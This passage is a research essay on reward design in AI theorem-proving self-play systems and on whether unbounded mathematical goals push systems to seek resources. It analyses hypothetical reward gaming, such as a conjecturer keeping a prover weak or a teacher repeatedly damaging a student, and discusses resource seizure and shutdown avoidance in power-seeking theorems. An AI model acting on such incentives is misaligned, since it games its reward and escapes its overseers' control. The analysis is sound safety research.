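- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four lists that Mathlib's community maintains, such as a well-known list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: the theorem's own description gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applies to 1,684 theorems.

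The labels overlap very little, so a pattern that all three share is unlikely to come from the habits of one group.

For each theorem, Gangloff measured 15 features that are available as soon as it is proved. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of assumptions and how surprising it is as measured by a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on and the range of subfields those results come from. A simple model learns a weight for each feature and adds up the weighted values to score the theorem. Gangloff withheld each theorem's name from the language models because it might reveal that the theorem is famous.

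Gangloff reports accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen highlighted theorem above a randomly chosen ordinary one. If two highlighted theorems score 9 and 4, and three ordinary ones score 7, 3 and 1, there are six pairs of one highlighted and one ordinary theorem. The highlighted theorem scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. He compares theorems only within the same subfield and tests each model on files it was not trained on.

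| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge that sees the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

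No single feature does as well as all of them together, which counts against systems that rely on one. Later use, which includes the compression saving, is the weakest predictor in the table, and adding it to the 15 features changes the results by at most 0.003. Bengio and Malkin's proposal concerns what is valuable, not what people highlight, so this doesn't refute it. But a system built to predict which theorems people highlight apparently doesn't have to wait to see how often each one is used later.

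A ranking with an AUROC of 0.783 is far from a reliable filter. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, it would place, on average, about 2,200 of them above a marked theorem.

### What the judge knows and what the groups share

The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model that rates each theorem from 0 to 9 for how significant mathematicians would consider it. The comparison is a little unfair because the features include the proof, which the judge did not see. When Gangloff gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and 0.045 better on listed ones. He attributes this to the model's information about which results people teach and survey, which no measurement of a single theorem can contain.

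Memory of particular papers doesn't seem to explain the judge's success. Gangloff also tested whether the judge could identify which results authors state in their introductions, using 1,418 papers posted after the language models were released. The judge did slightly better on these than on older papers. The features did much worse than the judge on ordinary papers, partly because informal proofs often don't state which earlier results they use.

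To measure how far the three groups agree, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights and a small adjustment for each group. He then dropped the adjustments and calculated how much of the score's advantage over guessing remained:

(AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, compared with 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour theorems with a long proof relative to the statement, a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields, and explicit assumptions. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't improve the predictions, so algebraists and probabilists seem to agree more than one might expect, at least about what these features can measure. Individual authors also have small but stable preferences of their own.

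All three groups belong to one community, whose members may have learned to value the same things. Gangloff therefore tested the shared weights on two other libraries of formal proofs. In Metamath's library, they predicted which theorems are on the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to that library (AUROC 0.769 versus 0.778). But they tended to rank theorems with names such as "commutative law" below ordinary ones (AUROC 0.416), because the weights favour depth and such laws are important for being basic.

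### When a system optimizes the score

Gangloff's labels record which theorems people chose to highlight, and they do so for many reasons. A theorem may be named because its author was famous or published first, or may be in a curriculum because it is easy to teach. An equally good result in a paper that few people read gets no label. Gangloff considers the labels a reasonable but imperfect proxy for interest.

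A larger problem arises if a conjecturer is rewarded for a high score. The weights describe theorems that people wrote for other reasons, but a model trained on the score would learn to produce any statement with the right features. It could produce short statements with tedious proofs, like the one about the millionth prime, or add assumptions that the theorem doesn't need. This would be another form of the clutter that SGS's unguided conjecturer learned to produce.

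Gangloff did not train a system on his score, but one of his experiments comes close to testing it. For 1,467 highlighted theorems, a language model wrote dull variants, and a prover confirmed that they were true. To illustrate, the square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. A dull variant might state this only for odd numbers above 100, or replace 8 with 4.

Without features based on the surrounding text, the score ranked the real theorem first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for a random choice. Those features were excluded because people wrote the text to lead up to the real theorem, so it reveals which theorem is real. The small advantage over chance came from learning patterns in the writing of the model that produced the variants. When Gangloff left one type of variant out of training and removed the features that directly reveal how a variant was made, the score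 did little better than chance on two types. On the third, special cases of the theorem, it ranked the real theorem higher in only 16% of pairs.

A conjecturer can produce enormous numbers of variants like these, so a score that doesn't distinguish them from the original would be a weak guide. The score is better at separating a main result from the minor lemmas around it, but in that task people have already discarded most of the dull alternatives.

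Definitions are even harder to judge. For the 2,735 definitions that Mathlib's authors marked as important, the features reached an AUROC of only 0.609 and the judge 0.549. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.677. Gangloff concludes that people value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for what they contain. This is a problem for systems like FERMAT, which have to decide which definitions to develop before using them. He suggests keeping a new definition provisionally and judging it by its use.

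### Whether machines can acquire mathematical taste

Hubert and colleagues describe how to give AI a sense of mathematical taste, interestingness or beauty as a "fascinating open research question". AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts, but they expect research mathematics to require theory building, in which the library keeps growing. Theory building would require the kind of judgment about definitions that Gangloff's features mostly failed to predict.

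Gangloff argues that the successes of 2026 don't settle the question. He cites an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. In both cases, the objective and most of the concepts were fixed in advance. The disproof combined ideas already in the literature, although nobody had thought to put them together. He thinks models don't yet explore as mathematicians do when they decide which questions and definitions deserve attention.

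In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different concern. Their declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026). They argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goals of conceptual understanding and insight (홍, *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, 2026). They add that people need time and contact with one another to reach those goals.

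The medallists also warn that mass-producing true and false statements ever faster may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop (정, 2026, *"수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다"*). This applies even more directly to conjecturers than to provers. LeanConjecturer's 3,776 surviving conjectures came from 40 files, and Mathlib has thousands of files. A good measure of interestingness would reduce how many conjectures people have to read, but it would not give them the understanding that the medallists have in mind.

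Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take many mathematicians, and Nguyen doesn't regard that as necessarily a fault.

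The disagreement is partly about who has to understand the mathematics, which can't be settled by scoring theorems. It also affects how long such a score would stay useful. If standards change as Nguyen expects, weights fitted to the theorems people have highlighted so far will gradually go out of date, and a system relying on them would need new human choices to learn from.

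## What the problem-posing model is rewarded for, and over what span

Interestingness scores, pass rates and guide ratings each evaluate one statement at a time. People usually describe a self-play system in broader terms, such as what they hope it will achieve over a whole run. They design the system with that goal in mind, but training updates the model's parameters using only the scores for individual statements.

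### The aim of a system and the reward of a model

Dong and Ma wanted an algorithm that could "self-improve indefinitely". Bailey and colleagues had a narrower aim for SGS. They wanted it to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 hard theorems, and the aim would be complete once it had proved them all.

In SGS, the reward used to train the conjecturer depends only on the current round's results and the guide's rating of the statement. It would be the same whether the researchers planned to stop after that round or run a thousand more.

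The conjecturer's instructions differ from its reward. SGS prompts it for a lemma that would help prove the target, without mentioning pass rates, rewards or rounds. The conjecturer that collapsed without the guide received the same request.

### Five designs compared

The table covers one example of each design. Its last column concerns whether training gives the problem-posing model credit for indirect effects. A problem posed now may change the prover, which may then affect the reward the problem-posing model receives in later rounds.

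| Design | What ends the work | Is there a highest score? | Does the reward move with the prover? | Can posing a problem now raise later reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen variant generator (AlphaProof's test-time training) | A proof of the target, or the end of the computing budget | The generator has no reward | The generator has no reward, but the choice of practice problems moves | No |
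| Current pass rate (STP) | People stop the run | Yes, because the selected conjectures share a fixed total weight | Yes | Yes, but training gives no credit for it |
| Pass rate times guide score (SGS) | People stop the run, or no unproved targets remain | Yes, 7 per conjecture | The pass rate moves, but the guide's standards don't | Yes, but training gives no credit for it |
| The learner's later progress (SOAR) | A limit of 200 teacher steps | Yes, 1 minus the student's starting accuracy | Yes | Yes, but training gives no credit beyond the current step |
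| Interestingness (FERMAT) | 60 seconds per exploration | The search for a score can count at most 180 listed items in number theory | No, because the prover doesn't learn | Yes, and the search gives credit for it |

FERMAT is the exception in the last column because it works on two time scales. Its score rates one concept at a time, but Tsoukalas and colleagues select the score by the results of whole explorations. A score that favours a definition outside their list can therefore still do well if that definition later leads to several items on the list. The definition affects later results through FERMAT's growing theory, since the prover stays the same.

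AlphaProof is at the other extreme, because Hubert and colleagues never train its variant generator on the prover's results.

### A ceiling in each round but none in the series

Suppose a conjecturer poses one problem per round and earns 1 − s whenever the prover's pass rate s is above zero. If the prover makes eight attempts, the most the conjecturer can earn in one round is again 7/8. Whether its score over n rounds also has a maximum depends on how the rewards combine.

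| How the rounds combine | Highest possible value | Does another rewarded round help? |
|---|---|---|
| Each round counts separately | 7/8 | No |
| Average of all rounds | 7/8 | Only if it beats the average so far |
| Sum of all rounds | 7n/8, which grows without limit | Yes |
| Sum in which each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before | Approaches 8.75 but never reaches it | Yes, but less each time |

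Both sums are open-ended objectives in the sense used earlier, because another round can always add to them. STP and SGS use neither sum, and score each conjecture only by the prover's results in the round in which the conjecturer wrote it. A program keeps starting new rounds, but the conjecturer's reward doesn't depend on whether more rounds follow.

SGS also rescales the rewards in every round so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 4 in one round and 0, 3 and 6 in another, both sets become 0, 1/2 and 1. The conjecturer therefore learns only from how its statements compare with one another in the same round, and multiplying all their rewards by the same factor has no effect on training.

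### Two conjectures, over one round or two

Suppose the conjecturer can choose between two problems in round 1, conjecture A with a pass rate of 1/4 and conjecture B with a pass rate of 1/2. The prover initially never solves a third, harder problem, C. Training on B would teach the prover a technique that raises its pass rate on C to 1/8. Training on A would raise the pass rate on A to 1/2 and change nothing else.

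| Choice in round 1 | Reward in round 1 | Best choice in round 2 | Reward in round 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | B, or A again | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| B | 1/2 | C | 7/8 | 1.375 |

A is the better choice if only the current round counts, but B is better if both rounds count equally, only because of C. Posing B and then A would give 1.25, the same as posing A and then B.

The result also depends on how much later rewards count. If the reward in round 2 is multiplied by a discount factor γ, B is the better choice when

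1/2 + (7/8)γ > 3/4 + (1/2)γ,

which means that γ must be greater than 2/3. One-round reward is the case in which γ is 0.

In this example the summed reward favors B, the better lesson, which is what people want from a curriculum. It would be harder to use in practice because the SGS prover trains on a large batch of problems every round. If C became solvable, it would be difficult to tell which earlier problem deserved the credit.

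### When a weaker prover earns the conjecturer more

Summing rewards can also favour bad teaching. Suppose the prover has a pass rate of 1/8 on a family of inequalities that can all be proved with the same substitution. The conjecturer can pose an inequality whose proof makes the substitution obvious, or inequalities that the prover occasionally solves by tricks that work only once. Either choice earns 7/8 in the first round, so a one-round reward doesn't distinguish between them.

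Suppose that after the clear example, the prover masters the family and the conjecturer has to move on to other problems, which have a pass rate of 1/2. The conjecturer's total reward over ten rounds is then 7/8 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.375. If the conjecturer instead keeps posing inequalities that need one-off tricks, the pass rate stays at 1/8 and the total is 10 × 7/8 = 8.75, so it gets more reward when the prover stays weak.

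This problem is general because the reward for each round is capped. A conjecturer with an endless supply of problems at a pass rate of 1/8 already earns the maximum every round. Improving the prover can't increase the conjecturer's total reward, and will reduce it if new problems of the right difficulty are hard to find. The reward therefore gives the conjecturer no reason to keep improving the prover, though people may want it to.

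In SGS, adding up the rewards would create a further conflict. SGS stops generating conjectures about a target once the prover has proved it, so each proof removes a chance for the conjecturer to earn reward. A lemma that made a target provable could then reduce the conjecturer's later rewards by more than it earned. The guide would not correct this, because it rates how useful a lemma looks and doesn't check whether the target was eventually proved.

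### Incentives that a longer span can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, before language models began posing theorems. They considered learners that change their own future data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A conjecturer likewise affects its future data by changing the prover.

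They tested whether training on immediate reward prevents a learner from exploiting such effects. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. As with conjectures A and B, a smaller reward now leads to a larger one later. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the later reward and defect.

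With REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, the agent almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's training still counted only the current reward. The copying added an outer loop of selection, which could favour agents that benefited from their own earlier moves.

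Cooperation appeared even when copying happened after every move, so a longer span was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that tends to cooperate probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit when the comparison happens. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, produced a related error without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

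Something similar could happen in self-play with a one-round reward. A kind of problem stops earning reward once the prover masters it, but if the prover practises a kind without improving, the pass rate stays low and the conjecturer keeps being rewarded for posing it. Over a long run, problems that teach little could therefore accumulate. This may have contributed to the collapse in SGS without the guide, but Bailey and colleagues did not test this.

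Researchers also create an outer loop when they choose between training runs. Bailey and colleagues tried four learning rates for each ordinary RL method and kept the one that solved the most problems after 500,000 attempted proofs, or about 19 rounds. SGS then used the rate chosen for REINFORCE. This selection was weak because it compared only four values of one setting, and the criterion was solved targets, which is what people wanted. Copying whole conjecturers according to their accumulated reward would be much closer to population-based training.

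As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation goes to another. In the small tests, this usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The equivalent in self-play would be to pair each conjecturer with a different prover every round, so that it would gain nothing from holding a prover back.

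The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change occurred only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the opportunity to influence users. A conjecturer that seems harmless in a short run might therefore behave differently after more training.

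### Rewarding progress makes influence the task

With a pass-rate reward, the conjecturer's effect on the prover is a by-product, whereas SOAR rewards the teacher directly for the student's gain in accuracy. Under SOAR, a problem that is hard for the student but doesn't improve its accuracy earns the teacher no reward.

The training method limits how the teacher can exploit this. At every step, Sundaram and colleagues compare several sets of practice problems on copies of the same student. The student's accuracy before practice is the same for every set and cancels out of the comparison, so the teacher gains nothing merely from starting with a weaker student. The teacher's prompt is the same at every step and contains no information about the student, so the teacher can adapt only through changes to its parameters.

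If the teacher's rewards were instead added up over many steps, the total would depend on what happened to the student between steps. Suppose each trained student becomes the next starting student, the test problems stay the same, and accuracy goes from 10% to 15%, back to 10%, and up to 15% again. The rewards are +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which add up to 0.05, the difference between the final and initial accuracy. In this case, the teacher can't increase the total by making the student forget and relearn.

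Counting declines as 0 would remove that protection. The same sequence would then earn 0.10, and a teacher could keep earning reward by repeatedly damaging and repairing the student. The total reward would have no limit, even though the student's accuracy could never exceed 100%.

Under a summed reward, SOAR's rule for keeping improvements could also let a teacher that produces no lasting improvement score higher than one that produces several. The student keeps nothing until the recent average reward exceeds 0.01, so a teacher that earned 0.009 at each of 200 steps would total 1.8 without any lasting improvement. A better teacher might produce several lasting improvements by earning 0.02 at 40 steps and nothing at the rest, for a total of 0.8.

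This problem is hypothetical, because SOAR compares only sets written at the same step, but reward does drop after an improvement. In one published run, the reward rose from steps 18 to 27, then fell when a better student replaced the old one. The next replacement did not come until steps 80 to 86. Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers without ever replacing the student, and these teachers produced less useful problems. Replacing the student therefore seems to improve teaching, even though it makes reward harder to earn.

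What a progress reward encourages also depends on how progress is measured. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a study of tutoring models, finds that the measure of learning determines whether such a reward favours teaching or simply telling the student the answer. The study used a single fixed language model as the student during training, so the tutors may have fitted their lessons to that model's particular weaknesses. A model that teaches provers could have the same problem, and testing its lessons on other provers would show whether they are useful more widely.

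### A training reward is not necessarily a model's goal

These comparisons concern what training makes more likely, which is only indirect evidence of what a trained model is trying to do. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of an incentive:

- It is present if some behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than by chance.
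- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the inequalities example, the conjecturer has an incentive to keep the prover weak if performance means total reward over ten rounds. Training on one round at a time may hide that incentive, and training on the total could reveal it. The conjecturer might still not act on it, because it would have to find problems that the prover can sometimes solve without learning the general technique.

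Pursuing an incentive doesn't show that a model has a goal. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the agent is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, so it can't represent the next round or make a plan. With an outer loop, it still learned to give up reward now for more later, because selection changed that number.

A language model can represent far more than that agent, so its behaviour is harder to interpret. If a conjecturer kept posing problems that taught the prover nothing, it might be holding the prover back to earn reward later, or it might be repeating a habit that training had reinforced. To test this, researchers could tell some conjecturers that the prover's parameters will no longer change and compare their problems with those from conjecturers that weren't told. A conjecturer seeking later reward would then have no reason to hold the prover back, but a habit would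 probably continue.

A reward with a ceiling doesn't guarantee a limited goal. One conjecturer might learn to write a certain style of inequality, while another might learn to seek problems that are as hard as possible for any prover. If they wrote the same statements during training, they would earn the same rewards, so training would not favour one over the other. They might behave differently only when they had new tools, a different prover or more time.

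## Whether an unbounded mathematical goal gives a system reason to seek resources

A system with tools and enough time could work on a theorem by first acquiring more computers. In an extreme version of this idea, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the story from a standard AI textbook. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version, "possibly" from Minsky, in which the machine wipes out humanity by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. It also explains that a purely mathematical goal illustrates the danger most directly because pursuing it requires only computing.

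People give Minsky's machine a precise statement, and a checker could recognize a proof of it. The worry can therefore arise even when a system doesn't set its own problems. But it depends on the machine being able to build computers, whereas the argument from a fixed checker concerns a prover that can only write proof steps.

### One theorem or as many as possible

The value of extra computing depends on the goal. Suppose a prover is working on a single theorem, and its chance of having found a proof after C days of computing is

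1 − e^(−0.01C).

The chance of success is 63% after 100 days, 99.3% after 500 and 99.995% after 1,000. Going from 500 days to 1,000 adds less than 0.7 percentage points.

Suppose a second prover has to prove as many different theorems as it can, and proves one every ten days. After C days it has proved C/10 theorems. Going from 500 days to 1,000 adds 50 theorems, and so does every further 500 days.

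If computing were free, even the first prover would always benefit a little from more of it. A proof earns the top score, but a system that plans ahead tries to raise its chance of finding one, and that chance stays below 1 however large C becomes. The system might even continue after finding a proof, to guard against mistakes. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post about why capable AI might pursue goals, imagines a very powerful chess program gathering computing power for this reason.

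The difficulty of the theorem matters too, because a very hard theorem can give a system nearly as much reason to expand as a goal with no end. If each day of computing had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the proof, an even chance of success would take about 693,000 days, which is 1,900 years on one machine or ten weeks on 10,000 machines. Until the system finds the proof, each extra day of computing is worth almost as much as the one before, as it is for the prover that counts theorems.

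### Budgets, costs and deadlines

A budget of 500 days limits both provers if they can't change it. The first has a 99.3% chance of success, and the second proves 50 theorems. If they could double the budget, the first prover's chance of success would barely rise, but the second would prove another 50 theorems.

A price for computing separates them more sharply. Let a proof of the single theorem be worth 1, each theorem in the count be worth 0.01, and a day of computing cost 0.0001. The first prover should stop when another day adds less than it costs, which is when

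0.01 · e^(−0.01C) = 0.0001.

This gives about 461 days, by which point the chance of a proof is 99%. The second prover gains 0.001 per day, ten times the cost, so it never has a reason to stop. A fixed price above 0.001 would make it stop at once. For it to buy some days and then stop, the price has to rise as it buys more. For example, if C days cost C²/10,000,000 in total, it does best by buying 5,000 days.

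Another remedy is to make later theorems worth less, as in the earlier example where the first is worth a half, the second a quarter and so on. That objective is still open-ended. But at the original price, the ten days needed for each theorem cost 0.001, slightly more than the tenth theorem is worth, so the prover should stop after nine.

The effect of a deadline is less predictable. Suppose a system can spend 20 days acquiring computers, proving nothing in that time, and then work ten times as fast.

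| Time allowed | Chance of proving one theorem, without and with the new computers | Theorems proved, without and with them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 18% and 0% | 2 and 0 |
| 30 days | 26% and 63% | 3 and 10 |
| 1,000 days | 99.995% and nearly 100% | 100 and 980 |

Under either goal, the system benefits from acquiring the new computers only if it has more than about 22 days. With a 30-day deadline, it has a strong incentive to acquire them even if its goal is to prove a single theorem, because it would probably fail without them. With 1,000 days, the single-theorem goal no longer gives it much incentive unless an earlier proof is worth more. If it is, the system still has a reason to acquire the computers, because they cut the average wait for a proof from 100 days to 30.

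### Four conditions for seeking resources

These calculations give the value of resources to a system that can get them. For a system to seek resources as part of a plan, four conditions have to hold:

- Goal: more resources would help it achieve its goal.
- World model: it represents things outside the formal system, such as computers, money or people, and how they affect its success.
- Access: it can take actions that reach those things.
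- Span: it has enough time for the gain to repay the effort, and the later gain counts towards its goal.

The table applies them to four systems. The last two are hypothetical.

| System | Goal | World model | Access | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, in a sealed environment | Yes, until it finds a proof | Very limited | No | One search |
| The conjecturer in SGS | Only indirectly | Some, from its training text | No | One round |
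| An agent with internet access that has to prove one theorem | Yes, until it finds a proof | Yes | Yes | Depends on the deadline |
| The same agent, told to prove as many theorems as possible | Yes, always | Yes | Yes | As long as it runs |

An unbounded goal strengthens the first condition and makes a long span more valuable, but it doesn't give the system a world model or access. For example, a prover that counts theorems in a sealed environment could always use more computing power but has no way to get it.

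A system can meet all four conditions and still not seek resources, because it may have other goals or follow rules that forbid it. A system without a plan might also acquire resources if training had rewarded it for doing so. That would require access to resources during training, which the provers described so far did not have.

### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into a theorem. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are available only if the agent has spent enough resources in that region, and actions can also produce resources. The agent must halt after finitely many steps. Its total score is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states, and it always picks a plan with the highest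 possible total.

The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually repay the energy it took to build them. The model has two main results for a region to which the agent is indifferent:

- If a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with some best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
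- If the resources from a cheap lunch there allow a higher score elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.

Suppose each mathematical proof uses 100 units of energy. A laboratory has some energy, and a region outside it has 1,000 units that the agent can collect with little effort. The agent is indifferent to the region itself.

| Goal | Energy in the laboratory | Best score without outside energy | Best score with it | Does every best plan take some? |
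|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theorem | 60 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| One theorem | 150 | 1 | 1 | No |
| As many theorems as possible | 150 | 1 | 11 | Yes |

In the second row, the agent has no reason either to take energy from outside or to leave it there. By the first result, some of its best plans involve taking resources it doesn't need. A bounded goal removes the incentive to take more once the agent has enough, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking resources from the outside region.

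A third result covers agents that care about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's score by at most some amount, every best plan takes resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds that amount. Suppose harming the outside region could lower the agent's score by at most 5 points. Proving one theorem can never raise the score by more than 1 point, so the result does not apply. In the last row of the table, the gain is 10 points, so the result applies. A fixed amount of concern can outweigh a bounded goal no matter how many resources are available, but a goal whose value keeps growing with resources can eventually outweigh that concern.

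In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, every region has finitely many states, so there is always a highest possible score and no agent has an open-ended objective. Their example is a universe of bits, where an agent scored on the number of 1s can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy and use a unit to change a 0 to a 1. If the regions it cares about start with enough 0s, the agent destroys all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, even though its score has a maximum.

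The model does not fully fit Minsky's machine, because its agent finds the best plan without searching for it, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare to being more or less omniscient. An omniscient machine would already know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true and have no use for supercomputers. They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal further incentives, including to acquire computing power and to learn logical truths that are hard to compute. Their model can represent extra computing only crudely, for example by letting an agent with certain resources act more often.

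Benson-Tilsen and Soares also discuss an old proposal by the economist Herbert Simon to build agents that accept any plan above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. A prover that needed only a 99% chance of success could stop after 461 days of computing. But a plan that used 10,000 days would also pass the threshold, and they object that a plan to build another powerful agent to do the work might pass too.

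### Where the theorems stop short

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A prover could likewise have a use for more computers without being willing to steal them.

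He finds the first two results of Benson-Tilsen and Soares plausible but unsurprising, since they concern agents that don't care about a region. He compares this to how he feels about the coffee beans he grinds every morning. When an agent does care, the designers in the model set how much each region counts. They could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into it.

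Thorstad also suggests bounding the agent's score, or having the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic. The agent would then multiply the action's value by γ or ignore actions for which γ is too low. The choice matters for a prover whose score is the number of theorems it proves. Suppose it can prove one theorem with its own computers or 11 by seizing a power station, and γ is 0.05 for the seizure. Multiplying gives the seizure a value of 0.55, so the prover doesn't seize the station. But if the seizure would yield 1,000 theorems, its value is 50, and the prover seizes the station. A low enough bound on the score or a minimum γ above 0.05 would prevent this.

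A goal of only proving theorems is the indifferent case, so the formal results apply to it more directly than to most goals. Thorstad objects that nobody has to build such an agent. That is reassuring only to the extent that designers can choose a trained system's goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model takes the weights in the agent's goal as given, but training doesn't set them so directly, because systems with different goals can earn the same reward.

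Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that, for most reward functions in a certain sense, an agent does best by keeping its options open. Being switched off leaves only one option, so such agents tend to avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best for most reward functions. A large enough formal system might serve as a Dreamland, since it would give a prover far more options than being switched off would, but no influence over the world. Counting options therefore doesn't show that a prover would look beyond mathematics.

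Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between these two. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that the claim may not predict much. For a mathematical goal, it is at least fairly safe to predict that more computing resources would help. It is unclear whether the system could get them or what other goals it would have.

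### Whether proving hard theorems requires agency

Some people think proof search is harmless whatever it proves, and their best argument is that its output is a proof. A business plan may involve borrowing money or deceiving a competitor, but if a prover submitted instructions to build more computers as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a checker would reject them. People don't have to trust the prover or find its argument persuasive. They could still use a result to cause harm, such as by breaking an encryption scheme, but that harm wouldn't come from the prover itself seeking anything.

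The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended a related view in a September 2021 written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, moderated by Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps with one model setting problems and another solving them, as in later self-play systems. He expected it could become far better than any human mathematician without having goals about the real world. He argued that people combine intelligence with strong drives because they evolved in environments where they had to survive. An AI trained on mathematics wouldn't have that history, so it might understand a great deal while being much less of an agent.

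Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was probably underestimating how much different abilities have in common. People prove theorems with mental abilities that evolved for making tools and dealing with other people, so an AI that learned to prove theorems might learn abilities that work elsewhere too. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars well, which also produces a system that can drive blue ones.

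But Yudkowsky did not claim that every powerful prover would be dangerous. If proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach could somehow save the world, he thought a relatively shallow system might be able to find the proof. It would learn a vast number of patterns through self-play and search deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, and the two still disagreed about that kind of system.

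Ngo returned to the question in the discussion under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* The post paraphrases an argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that most of the possible plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources, often in ways harmful to people. The search for a plan would then be dangerous even if the AI only wrote the plan down. Ngo replied that the same argument could be made with "win a chess game", "solve the Riemann hypothesis" or "take over the galaxy" in place of "cure cancer". It clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't tell which tasks are dangerous from the form of the argument alone.

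One commenter suggested that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. By that standard, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the problem is hard but isolated. Another objected that a capable agent might acquire resources first if that was easier than attacking a hard problem directly. Ngo agreed that a strongly agentic system would do better, but claimed that one isn't necessary, so the first AI to solve a problem like this need not be strongly agentic.

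The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ngo asks what the least agentic system that could prove the theorem would be like, while his critics ask what a powerful agent would do if given the theorem to prove. Both could be right, in which case whether the goal leads a system to seek resources depends on which kind of system people build.

### Stating a theorem worth proving

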